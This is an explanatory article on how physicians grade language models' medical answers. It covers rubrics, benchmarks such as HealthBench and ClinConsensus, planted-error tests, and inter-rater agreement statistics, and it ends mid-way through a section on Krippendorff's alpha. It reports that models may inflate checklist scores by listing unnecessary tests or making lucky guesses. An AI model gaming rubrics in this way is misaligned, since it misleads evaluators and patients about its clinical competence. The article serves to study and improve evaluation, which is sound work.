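# Physician-graded evaluations of language models, and what expert disagreement means for AI oversight

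## How a physician-graded study works

In a physician-graded evaluation, physicians read and score a language model's answers to medical questions. A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers then treat the scores as a measure of how often the model's advice is sound and how that advice compares with a doctor's.

Studies use physician graders because free-text answers come without an answer key. A computer can mark a multiple-choice exam, which is how Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, could report that Google's Flan-PaLM model got 67.6% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam right. Patients, however, ask open-ended questions, and two good replies to the same question may look quite different. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test set of Chinese online consultations, gives this as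 the reason for not marking answers against a single reference reply. Some older collections of patient questions include reference answers, but Singhal and colleagues set these aside because many came from automated tools or from non-clinicians such as librarians. Someone with medical training therefore has to read each answer and judge its quality.

### One question from start to finish

In an invented example, a 61-year-old man writes, "I started amlodipine for my blood pressure three weeks ago and now my ankles swell up every evening. Should I stop taking it?" Ankle swelling is a common side effect of amlodipine and usually harmless, but it can also point to heart failure, so a good answer has to both reassure and warn him.

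Researchers begin by gathering health questions. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 exchanges drawn at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified credentials answer health questions. Singhal and colleagues used 140 questions, 100 of them common search-engine queries. Neither source is much like a clinic, where the doctor may already know the patient. Ayers and colleagues name this difference as their study's main limitation.

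The researchers then put each question to the model in a fresh session, so that no earlier conversation affects the reply. Many also collect a physician's answer for comparison, under conditions that vary widely. Ayers and colleagues used replies that volunteer physicians had posted on Reddit, which averaged 52 words and were probably easier to beat than the physicians' answers in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), the study of Google's later Med-PaLM 2 model. Physicians in that study had no time limit, could look things up and knew that they were writing for a lay reader.

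Researchers then blind the graders by hiding who or what wrote each answer. Ayers and colleagues cut phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", shuffled each pair of replies and labelled them 1 and 2. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* shows why this matters. It repeated their comparison with online participants, who gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a physician had written, whoever the real author was. Removing the name may not be enough, though. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, evaluators recognised nearly every chatbot answer.

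Graders, who in these studies are usually physicians, then score the model's answer to the man with swollen ankles. The group of graders whose scores a study uses is called the panel. They follow a rubric, the written rules for scoring, and each item in it is a criterion. The rubric for Med-PaLM, the medical model that Singhal and colleagues built from Flan-PaLM, has twelve questions, including how the answer relates to scientific consensus, how much harm it could do and whether it leaves out anything important. According to the study's preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), the team developed the wording through focus groups and interviews with clinicians. Three clinicians then each graded 25 question-and-answer pairs from every dataset, and the team revised the instructions until the three approached the ratings in the same way, though such agreement doesn't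 guarantee that their ratings were correct.

Other rubrics use narrow criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. One criterion for the amlodipine question might be "Tells the patient to seek urgent help if he becomes short of breath." Suppose the model wrote that he should call his doctor if he feels breathless. Two graders mark the criterion as met. The third marks it as not met because she thinks calling the doctor is too slow for possible heart failure. The same three graders rate the answer's overall quality 4, 4 and 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. When graders give the same answer different scores, the result is called a split grade.

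A study usually needs one score per answer, so it combines its graders' scores into a reference label, the score it treats as correct. For overall quality, averaging gives 3.3 and a majority vote gives 4. Adjudication, which settles a split by a further grader or by discussion, could give 2 if the third physician persuades the others. All of these methods are in use. Ayers and colleagues averaged three graders' scores, which they describe as suited to outcomes with "no ground truth", such as the judging of figure skating. In *Can large language models be trusted?*, which tested answers about depression around childbirth, a third senior physician settled any difference between two graders. The two reviewers in *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* discussed their differences until they agreed, over a set of 6,600 responses. Singhal and colleagues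 had only one clinician grade each answer, so they could not detect disagreement.

The published result is typically an average score, or the share of answers in some category, with a margin of error. Singhal and colleagues estimated theirs by recomputing the results on 1,000 random resamples of the data. If each answer has only one grade, readers can't tell from this margin whether a low grade reflects a poor answer or a harsh grader. To tell them apart, a study needs several independent grades of the same answer. Researchers can then calculate inter-rater reliability, which is how closely the graders agree. The usual statistic is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa varies widely between studies. It exceeded 0.8 on ten of the twelve rubric questions in the Med-PaLM 2 study, while *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language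 model chatbot*, which tested answers to medication enquiries, reports 0.111.

High reliability does not establish validity, which is whether a score measures what the researchers want it to. Three graders might agree perfectly on top marks for the amlodipine answer because they all overlooked the possibility of heart failure. The Med-PaLM 2 team's graders agreed closely, but the team acknowledged that nobody had formally validated the rubric.

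### From the 2023 studies to rubric benchmarks

The studies that made this procedure familiar tested models that are now outdated. Ayers and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in December 2022. Their graders preferred the chatbot's reply to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, and rated 78.5% of chatbot replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of physicians' replies. The chatbot's replies were also about four times as long. When compared only with physician replies above the 75th percentile of length, the chatbot's replies were preferred 62.0% of the time, so length may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. The graders were also coauthors of the paper and did not score accuracy separately from overall quality, and these weaknesses are harder to adjust for than length.

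Singhal and colleagues did ask about accuracy, harm and omissions separately, and the answers point in different directions.

| Share of answers that clinicians judged to be | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Written by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Potentially harmful | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Missing important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
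| Containing incorrect or inappropriate material | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

Med-PaLM looks level with the clinicians on consensus and harm. But its answers contain incorrect or inappropriate material about thirteen times as often as the clinicians' answers do, and slightly more often than those of the model it came from. The top and bottom rows, each read alone, would give very different ideas of the system, even though both come from the same graders reading the same answers.

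Scores for single answers no longer clearly separated Med-PaLM 2 from physicians, so the researchers had graders compare answers directly. For each of 1,066 questions, graders saw two answers and chose the better one on each of nine points. They favoured the model over physicians on eight of the nine. This became the study's best-known finding, but the researchers did not measure how far graders agreed in these comparisons. The high kappa values come from the earlier scoring of single answers. The researchers also noted that the model's answers were longer, which may have helped it.

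Studies of newer models have often found wider gaps. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* again used health questions from Reddit and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 outscored replies from physician-tagged accounts in every domain except referencing. In Kenya, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that clinicians had a mean score of 2.86 for following medical guidelines, compared with 4.25 to 4.72 for the models. In the study of medicines advice, however, physicians did better than ChatGPT.

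By then much of the field had moved to larger, reusable tests. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and described a shift from testing knowledge to assessing practice, when models were routinely beating people on licensing exams. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinAlign* (2026). *ClinConsensus* (2026) covers 2,500 cases in 36 specialties. At this scale physicians cannot read every answer from every new model, so they increasingly write or approve criteria that an automated grader (a language model that scores another model's answers) can apply. Physician grades are still used to check that grader. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such grades from 186 physicians.

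### What 71 studies did

Most physician-graded studies are much smaller than this. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies that used human graders, found gaps in their reliability and generalisability, and proposed a common workflow. The most recent broad review, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), suggests that researchers still largely design their own evaluation methods. "Reliability" here means whether people can trust a model's answers, not whether graders agree.

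Yang and colleagues searched four databases for papers from January 2016 to July 2025 and added the first 300 results from Google Scholar to catch preprints. This produced 4,347 records, 2,525 after removing duplicates, which two researchers screened independently. They reviewed the full text of 254 database papers and excluded 190, including 105 that were mainly about choosing or optimising a model. Citation searches added seven papers, for a total of 71. All date from 2023 or later, and all but one tested ChatGPT. Because the review excludes papers on technical development, it mostly covers tests of existing chatbots rather than developers' evaluations of their own models, such as Med-PaLM.

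The table adds together the review's separate counts for clinical and public health studies.

| Who graded | 1–2 graders | 3–5 graders | 6 or more | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians of one specialty | 20 | 17 | 14 | 51 |
| Clinicians of several specialties | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Clinicians together with non-clinicians | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Non-clinicians only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Not clearly reported | – | – | – | 3 |

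Forty-seven of the 71 studies had five graders or fewer, and 20 relied on one or two clinicians from a single specialty. Agreement can't be measured with only one grader, and two graders who disagree can't produce a majority. A hand surgeon probably knows best whether advice about hand surgery is right, but when all the graders share a specialty, any habit of thought common to it may pass into the reference labels unnoticed. Yang and colleagues also found a mismatch in some studies, where clinicians graded how understandable an answer would be to patients.

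Five-point scales were the most common format, used in 24 of the 71 studies, followed by rubrics that the researchers wrote themselves, used in 23. Only two studies were classed as using validated instruments, which are standard questionnaires such as DISCERN for judging written health information, although some of the 14 that combined methods also used one. The studies also differed in how they defined their measures. "Usefulness" in one study could be closer to relevance, completeness or clarity in another, and five studies did not define their measures at all. Twelve studies assessed whether an answer might cause harm, which is a low number for a technology that patients consult about their medicines.

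The limitation these studies reported most often was the subjectivity of the graders. In clinical studies, the next most common was having too few graders, while public health studies more often cited narrow panels and the lack of standard measures. Some studies reported that graders interpreted the same criterion differently or had trouble distinguishing adjacent points on a scale.

Yang and colleagues did not record blinding or agreement statistics, but narrower reviews have. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* found that 6 of 24 studies clearly reported full blinding and 10 reported agreement statistics. In *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, 24 of 31 studies lacked blinding. These reviews cover different questions and partly different kinds of study, so their figures can't be combined into one rate. They suggest that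 many published results rely on grades whose consistency nobody has reported.

### The same problem in AI oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Anyone who trains or tests a model needs to tell good work from bad, which is harder when the work is so specialised or so long that an ordinary reader would miss the mistakes. The proposed methods give a human judge help, such as a second AI system that looks for flaws in the first one's answer. To find out whether the help works, researchers need to compare the judge's verdicts with the correct ones, which on difficult questions often have to come from experts.

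The amlodipine answer shows where this can go wrong. If a layperson, with an AI system's help, decides that the warning about breathlessness was not urgent enough, the score depends on how the researchers settled the physicians' split grade. A majority vote would make the layperson wrong and cost the oversight method a point, while the same judgment, based on the same reasoning, would earn a point if a senior physician had settled the grade and sided with the dissenting grader. How much this matters depends on how often qualified people disagree. In the HealthBench grades that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, physicians split on 22.5% of cases, even though most cases had only two graders.

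## Rubrics: turning a medical answer into a score

The same answer can earn very different scores under different rubrics, even when every grader agrees about what it says. For example, a model might tell the man whose ankles swell on amlodipine that this is a common side effect and nothing to worry about, and that he shouldn't stop the tablets on his own. It might add that putting his feet up in the evening may help, that he should see his doctor within two weeks to discuss a lower dose, such as 5 mg, or a different drug, and that he should call the doctor if he feels breathless.

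### One answer, three scores

With the simplest rubric, the grader reads the whole answer and gives it one overall rating, usually on the five-point scale that Yang and colleagues found to be the most common format. She might choose 4 because the advice is mostly sound but the warning about breathlessness is weak. Her rating can reflect anything she notices, including problems the study's designers didn't foresee. But the number doesn't show her reasons, and another physician might give a 4 because the answer is correct but curt.

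Some scales reduce this guesswork by defining each point. The Bond score, for example, rates a list of possible diagnoses as 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A list gets a 5 if it includes the correct diagnosis (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, 2026).

A weighted rubric assigns points to criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't. Criteria for useful content are worth positive points, and those for misleading or dangerous content are worth negative points. Here is a short invented rubric for the amlodipine question, marked as two of the three graders would mark it.

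| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to seek urgent help if he becomes short of breath | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Explains that ankle swelling is a common side effect of amlodipine | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Advises him not to stop the tablets before speaking to a doctor | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Asks about other symptoms or past heart or kidney disease | +4 | No | 0 |
| Says that the swelling is nothing to worry about | −4 | Yes | −4 |

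The usual formula divides the points earned by the maximum available:

Score = (sum of points for all criteria the answer meets) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

The answer earns 20 of a possible 28 points, or 71%. Negative criteria reduce the points earned but not the points possible, so a perfect answer scores 100% and a very bad one can fall below zero. The point values are also a medical judgment. Whoever wrote this rubric decided that the urgent warning mattered most, so the graders' disagreement over it can change the score a lot. If the third grader is right that "call the doctor" is not urgent enough, the answer earns 10 of 28 points and its score drops to 36%.

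An additive checklist gives one or more points for each recommended action and takes none away. For this patient it might have twelve one-point items: raising the legs, a follow-up visit, a lower dose, a different drug, a blood pressure check, an examination of the legs, listening to the heart and lungs, a kidney function test, a urine test, a blood test for heart failure, an electrocardiogram and a heart ultrasound. The model's answer includes the first four, so it gets 33%. A reply that listed all twelve would get 100%, although a man with mild swelling from a new tablet probably doesn't need a heart ultrasound.

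The same answer scored 4 out of 5, 71% and 33% under different rubrics, so a percentage from one can't be compared with a percentage from another.

### How the large benchmarks score answers

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, scores answers against weighted criteria. Language models generated most of the conversations, some starting from search queries or deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the physicians came from 26 specialties and 60 countries and that each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 checks the answer against one criterion at a time.

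HealthBench also has 34 "consensus criteria", each of which applies to many conversations. All the physician grades that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed concern these criteria. Researchers therefore know how much physicians agree only on these 34, and agreement could be higher or lower on the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for particular conversations.

HealthBench Professional covers questions that clinicians ask in their own work. Farrow and colleagues describe 525 tasks from 190 physicians in more than 50 countries. The tasks include giving advice about a patient's diagnosis or treatment, helping with notes and other documents, and providing research evidence. Physicians wrote a short rubric for each task, with an average of 2.16 criteria, compared with 11.45 for the HealthBench questions in the same study. When a rubric has only two criteria, most of a long answer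 has no effect on its score.

*ClinConsensus*, by contrast, gives every case exactly 30 criteria. In a pilot, most cases needed between 28 and 32 to cover their main content. Physicians spent roughly 8 to 16 hours writing each case. About 42% of the criteria appear in only one case. All 30 criteria count equally, so an answer loses as much for omitting an emergency warning as for omitting a courtesy. The paper acknowledges this weakness and leaves weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

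*ClinConsensus* also sets a minimum number of criteria that an answer must meet to score above zero. The team asked physicians at leading Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded their answers. These met 34% of the criteria on average, or about 10 of 30, so the team set the minimum at 10. An answer that reaches the minimum scores (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, so meeting 15 criteria gives a score of 29% rather than 50%.

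The eleven models' average scores ranged from 39.6% to 52.1% by simple counting, but only from 17.8% to 32.9% with the threshold. Most of this gap, which the paper presents as its central finding, comes from the threshold formula. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria and had a threshold score of 32.9%. If it had met exactly 52.1% in every case, that score would have been about 32%. A more informative result is that the models met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those on disclaimers and communication, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the clinical content of the particular case.

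The physicians' own answers scored 34%, much lower than the models' answers. When two groups of physicians graded answers from the eleven models on a sample of 250 cases, one group marked 51% of the criteria as met and the other 54%. The models scored this high even though the team had already removed cases on which earlier models scored above 50%. The comparison is rough because the two samples of cases differ. The models may have given better advice, but doctors often answer the question and stop, and such an answer will miss many of the 30 items however good the advice is.

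### Planting errors in the answers

If a rubric measures the quality of medical advice, making the advice worse should lower the score. Suppose someone changes "a lower dose, such as 5 mg" in the amlodipine answer to "a lower dose, such as 50 mg", which is five times the usual maximum daily dose. None of the five weighted criteria mentions a dose, so the answer still gets 71%. It still suggests lowering the dose, so it also keeps its 33% on the checklist. A physician giving an overall rating might lower it from 4 to 1 if she noticed the change.

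Farrow and colleagues tried this on a large scale. They started with answers that OpenAI's o3 model had written to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a test set built from online medical cases. They also listed 13 kinds of medical error and revised the list with clinicians' help. For each answer, two language models identified which kinds of error could plausibly occur in it. A dosage error, for instance, is plausible only if the answer mentions a drug.

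Another model then inserted a single error and changed nothing else in the answer. It did not choose the error to fit the rubric, so the test measures how well the criteria cover mistakes their writers may not have anticipated. A program checked that the edit was small, and a different model checked that the error was present, could affect the patient's care and read naturally. An automated grader then scored the original and altered answers separately, using each benchmark's own rubric.

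| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

On all three benchmarks, adding a medical error most often left the score unchanged. HealthBench Professional had the weakest results, which fits its short rubrics. A planted error should not improve an answer, so many of the rises in the last column probably occurred because the grader marked the same criterion differently on its second reading. The same inconsistency must have caused some of the falls in the first column, so even 31.1% probably overstates how often the HealthBench rubrics registered the error.

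Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs to check whether the errors were trivial, which would be a possible defence of the rubrics. Two reviewers looked at each pair, and in 80.3% of the reviews they said that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The next table compares their answers with the share of HealthBench pairs in which the score fell.

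| Planted error | Reviewers: could change care | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting when the patient needs medical attention | 100% | 72.8% |
| Recommends the wrong treatment | 94.4% | 60.5% |
| Recommends a treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 94.4% | 56.7% |
| Leaves out a critical step | 94.4% | 33.6% |
| Gives the wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% |
| Gives the wrong numerical threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 100% | 15.8% |
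| Invents a study, statistic or guideline | 50.0% | 18.8% |

The reviewers' figures rest on only 18 reviews per kind of error, but the results for doses and thresholds are hard to dismiss. Every reviewer who saw one of these errors thought it could change the patient's care, yet the score did not fall at least four times in five. The likely reason is that rubric authors can foresee the need for an emergency warning but can't list every wrong number a model might produce. The results for invented evidence are less clear. One altered answer cited a fictitious registry study for a true statistic about hair transplants. A doctor thought this might persuade a patient to consent to the operation, while a physiotherapist thought it would not affect the patient's care.

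Changing the automated grader helped somewhat. On a similar set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, GPT-4.1 gave the altered answer a lower score in 30.8% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39.8% and GLM 5.2 in 40.9%. But GLM 5.2 also gave the altered answer a higher score in 17.2% of pairs.

The study's planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own, and nobody checked that o3's original answers were free of mistakes. The reviewers saw each change highlighted beside the original text, so their answers show that the errors matter, but not that a physician reading the altered answer alone would have spotted them. The study also did not test overall ratings by physicians, so it does not show that such ratings would solve the problem.

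Farrow and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to add a criterion for each kind of error on their list. With these criteria, the grader caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments on a subset of HealthBench. However, it had the advantage of being told exactly which errors to look for, and it also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones.

The other remedy was to break an answer into separate claims and check each one with a web search. The researchers applied this to 380 pairs in which the original and altered answers had received the same score. The system picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught a little over three quarters of these errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Without a physician to check those claims, nobody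 knows how many are false alarms and how many are o3's own mistakes.

### Credit for long lists

Planting errors in answers tests whether a rubric misses bad advice. A separate problem with additive checklists is that a model may gain points by recommending far more than the patient needs.

This objection concerns one of the best-known results of 2026, published in *Science*. Brodeur and colleagues reported that an OpenAI model scored 89% on the Grey Matters cases, a set of questions about managing patients. Physicians in an earlier study had scored 34%. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter posted in response to the paper, allenlimd argues that the rubric partly explains this gap. One question asks how to investigate unexplained weight loss and offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, as does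 asking whether the patient can afford food. Unnecessary tests lose no points. allenlimd notes an exception in a question about antibiotics, where clinically wrong choices earn zero, but even that question deducts no points.

The letter's most striking example involves another of the same paper's rubrics, which scores testing plans from 0 to 2. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, along with consultations with four specialists. The plan scored 1, which means "helpful", although it would have been slow, expensive and painful for a real patient.

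These examples show that a model could gain points by listing, but not how much of the 55-point gap arose that way. The letter offers indirect evidence, since the model's lead was largest on the Grey Matters checklist and small or absent on tasks that required more focused judgment, such as naming the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. But these experiments also used different cases and comparison groups, so the rubric is only one possible explanation. Rescoring the same answers with points deducted for unnecessary tests would test this directly.

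The letter also cites the paper's emergency department experiment, in which the model and two physicians assessed the same 76 patients. On arrival, when little information was available, the model put the right diagnosis first in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. By admission, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%. If these figures count only the first diagnosis, according to the letter's description, a longer list would not have helped, although allenlimd sees them as further evidence that rubrics favour long lists when information is scarce. The experiment better supports the letter's other complaint, that the Grey Matters result relies on physicians from an earlier study, because the gap was much smaller than 55 points when the model and the physicians assessed the same patients at the same time.

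Buckley and colleagues, who include Brodeur, have since published evidence relevant to the same concern. They gave GPT-5 only the opening words of each medical case, asked for an answer, then added more words and asked again. They scored the answers with PrecepTron, a language model they had trained to imitate physicians' grades. Fifty of the cases were difficult diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. All fifty appeared in 2025 or later, after GPT-5's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them.

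A typical case runs to about 1,080 words. When GPT-5 was given 50 tokens or fewer (about 40 words), its list of ten diagnoses included the right one in 42% of cases (21 cases). The right diagnosis was among the first three in 14% and came first in 12% (6 cases). The model's first guess was therefore wrong in most of the cases counted in the 42%, and reporting that figure alone could suggest that it can solve nearly half of these puzzles from a sentence or two.

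A list of ten diagnoses has some use, since doctors also write down several possibilities before ordering tests. But the list's length affects the score more when the model has less information. The letter reports that with full case descriptions, o1-preview's score rose from 66.3% for the first diagnosis to 81.2% for the first ten, an increase of less than a quarter. When GPT-5 was given only the opening words, its score more than tripled. The models and cases differ, but the pattern makes sense, because a list of common explanations for an older patient's fever will often contain the right one by luck.

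Buckley and colleagues ran the same test on five Grey Matters questions. GPT-5 reached at least 80% of the maximum score on four of them within the first 50 tokens of the case, and on three of those within 10. The researchers note that these questions often contain the key clinical details themselves, so the model had more information than the opening of the case. They also suggest that rubrics in earlier studies "may reward good guesses rather than true clinical reasoning". This supports the letter's concern about the checklist, since a model that can earn most of the points after ten tokens of the case has not had to weigh much evidence about the patient.

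### Narrow criteria, broad criteria and guidelines

One response to all these problems is to write narrower criteria. To apply "gives accurate advice", a grader has to decide what is accurate, whereas she can check directly whether an answer "says that the usual maximum dose of amlodipine is 10 mg a day". Graders should agree more easily on whether an answer meets narrow criteria, but these cover only what their writers thought to include.

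Farrow and colleagues measured part of this trade-off with 490 pairs of answers to medical research questions, one correct and one false. Three language models of different ability graded the answers. Under a generic rubric of twelve broad criteria, the weakest grader preferred the correct answer 58% of the time and the strongest 79%, counting ties as half. Under a detailed rubric that named facts for each question, these rates rose to 79% and 83%. The weakest grader gained most because it no longer had to supply the medical knowledge. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the strongest grader's rate on the hardest pairs fell from 79% to 66%. The test conditions were favourable because the system that wrote the detailed rubrics had access to the research summary behind each correct answer.

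The evidence that narrow wording makes physicians agree is weaker. Borgohain and Mariathas used three language models to classify HealthBench's consensus criteria as factual, procedural or evaluative. About 70% were evaluative, though the models agreed only moderately on which ones. Physicians disagreed more often on criteria with more evaluative content. But evaluative content, criterion length and answer length together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depends on the particular case, so making the criteria more precise might do little to increase agreement.

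Closer agreement on a rubric's existing criteria would not help it catch a wrong dose that none of them mentions. Broad criteria let a grader penalise a dangerous dose, but the score then depends more on what she knows and notices. Combining specific and broad criteria with a separate check of factual claims seems better than using either kind alone, although the false alarms in Farrow and colleagues' search experiment show that the factual check is not yet reliable.

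Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria from their own judgment, an approach that Mutisya and colleagues have criticised. As Borgohain and Mariathas summarise the argument, evaluations that rely on expert opinion instead of clinical guidelines with tracked versions may increase disagreement. Graders can all consult the same guideline, and a recorded version lets later researchers check whether a criterion is out of date. If a rubric records only its writers' opinions, a model can lose points for following good evidence that they didn't know or didn't accept.

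Using guidelines still requires judgment. Different countries' guidelines can recommend different things, so someone has to choose between them. The physicians who wrote criteria for *ClinConsensus* drew on guidelines, and its bank of general criteria gives preference to Chinese guidelines, then East Asian ones, then those from further afield. That order makes sense for a Chinese benchmark but wouldn't for a Kenyan clinic. Guidelines also leave many questions unsettled. A guideline can give the maximum dose of amlodipine, but graders may still have to decide whether "call your doctor if you feel breathless" is urgent enough for a man whose ankles have been swelling for three weeks.

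## Measuring how far graders agree

Researchers can measure inter-rater reliability with several different statistics, and for a single set of grades one can be 0.11 and another 0.80.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of answers that received the same grade from both graders. Suppose two physicians each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. They both pass 42, both fail 42, and disagree on the other 16, with each physician passing eight that the other fails. Percent agreement is 84%.

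Some of this agreement would occur even if neither physician had read the answers. Each of them passes 50 of the 100. If they had handed out those passes at random, both would have passed about 25 answers and both would have failed about 25, so they would have agreed half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. If the physicians pass shares p1 and p2 of the answers, then:

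Pe = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

In this example kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.68. The physicians achieved 68% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

### How 84% agreement can give a kappa of 0.11

Now suppose the answers come from a better model. Both physicians pass 82 answers, both fail 2, and they again disagree on 16, with each physician passing 8 of those. They still agree on 84% of the answers. But each physician now passes 90 answers, and two people who each passed 90% at random would agree 82% of the time (81% where both pass and 1% where both fail). Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11.

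Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a review of AI models for mapping and satellite data, raters agreed on one item for 13 of 14 models, yet kappa was 0.00 because nearly all the scores were the same.

Whether the low kappa is misleading depends on what the grades are for. In the mostly passed set, each physician fails ten answers, but they agree on only two of these, so when one physician fails an answer, the other does too only one time in five. This is a problem for anyone trying to find dangerous answers, and it is easy to miss in the 84% agreement rate. The disagreement matters less to someone who only wants to know what share of answers is acceptable, since both physicians put it at 90%.

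The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction, known as AC1. It has the same formula as kappa but a different value for chance agreement:

Pe = 2 × q × (1 − q)

Here q is the average share of answers that the two graders pass. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) explains that Gwet's approach estimates how often at least one grader is grading at random, based on how evenly the grades divide. If half the answers pass, the estimate is 100%. Guesses on a pass-or-fail question match half the time, so Pe is 0.50, the same as for kappa. If 90% pass, the estimate is 36%, and half of that gives a Pe of 0.18. AC1 for the mostly passed set is therefore (0.84 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18), or 0.80. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that Pe in this formula can't exceed 0.5, which is why AC1 stays high in cases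 where kappa drops sharply.

The weakness of AC1 is that it can be high for graders who pass nearly everything without reading carefully. Two physicians who each passed a random 90% of answers would have an AC1 of 0.78, close to the 0.80 in the example. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out more generally in *Multi-Label Agreement* that AC1 can be positive for graders who decide at random, if they share a lopsided pass rate.

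The next table adds two statistics. PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at 50% regardless of the grades, so it equals twice the observed agreement, minus 1. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for agreement on passes and one for agreement on failures. F1 for failures is twice the number of answers that both physicians failed, divided by the total number of failing grades they gave.

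| Statistic | Balanced set (42 passed by both, 42 failed by both) | Mostly passed set (82 and 2) | Random graders who each pass 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| AC1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| PABAK | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Macro F1 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

In the mostly passed set, F1 is 0.91 for passes and 0.20 for failures. Their average, the macro F1, is 0.56, which is low enough to show a problem. But macro F1 does not correct for chance, so readers also need to know that random graders would score 0.50.

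Statisticians still argue about which correction is right. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa's formula treats every grade as if it were random. The same paper quotes a reply by Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is hard to achieve by any measure when the cases are very alike. On this view, the kappa of 0.11 is accurate, because the physicians' grades do little to separate better answers from worse ones.

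*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared many statistics on a million possible tables of grades and favoured AC1 over kappa. However, for pass-or-fail grades its benchmark equals PABAK, which is just percent agreement on a different scale, so any measure that follows percent agreement was bound to do well. A better argument for AC1 comes from simulations cited by Menzner and Leidner, which found that it varies less than kappa between small samples. Menzner and Leidner also cite Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 is based on a different model and so can't simply replace kappa.

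Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose their main statistic before they see the results, and to report it with the observed agreement, the share of answers receiving each grade and at least one alternative statistic. For two graders, publishing four counts would be simpler still: the answers both passed, those both failed, those only the first passed and those only the second passed. Readers could then calculate any of these statistics themselves. Without such information, a low kappa is hard to interpret. In the study of a medication chatbot that reported a kappa of 0.111, for example, the graders could have agreed on very little or passed almost everything.

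### Rating scales and larger panels

On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so the penalty for a two-point gap is four times that for a one-point gap. On one scale in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, all the disagreements were a single step, and weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than ordinary kappa.

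Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

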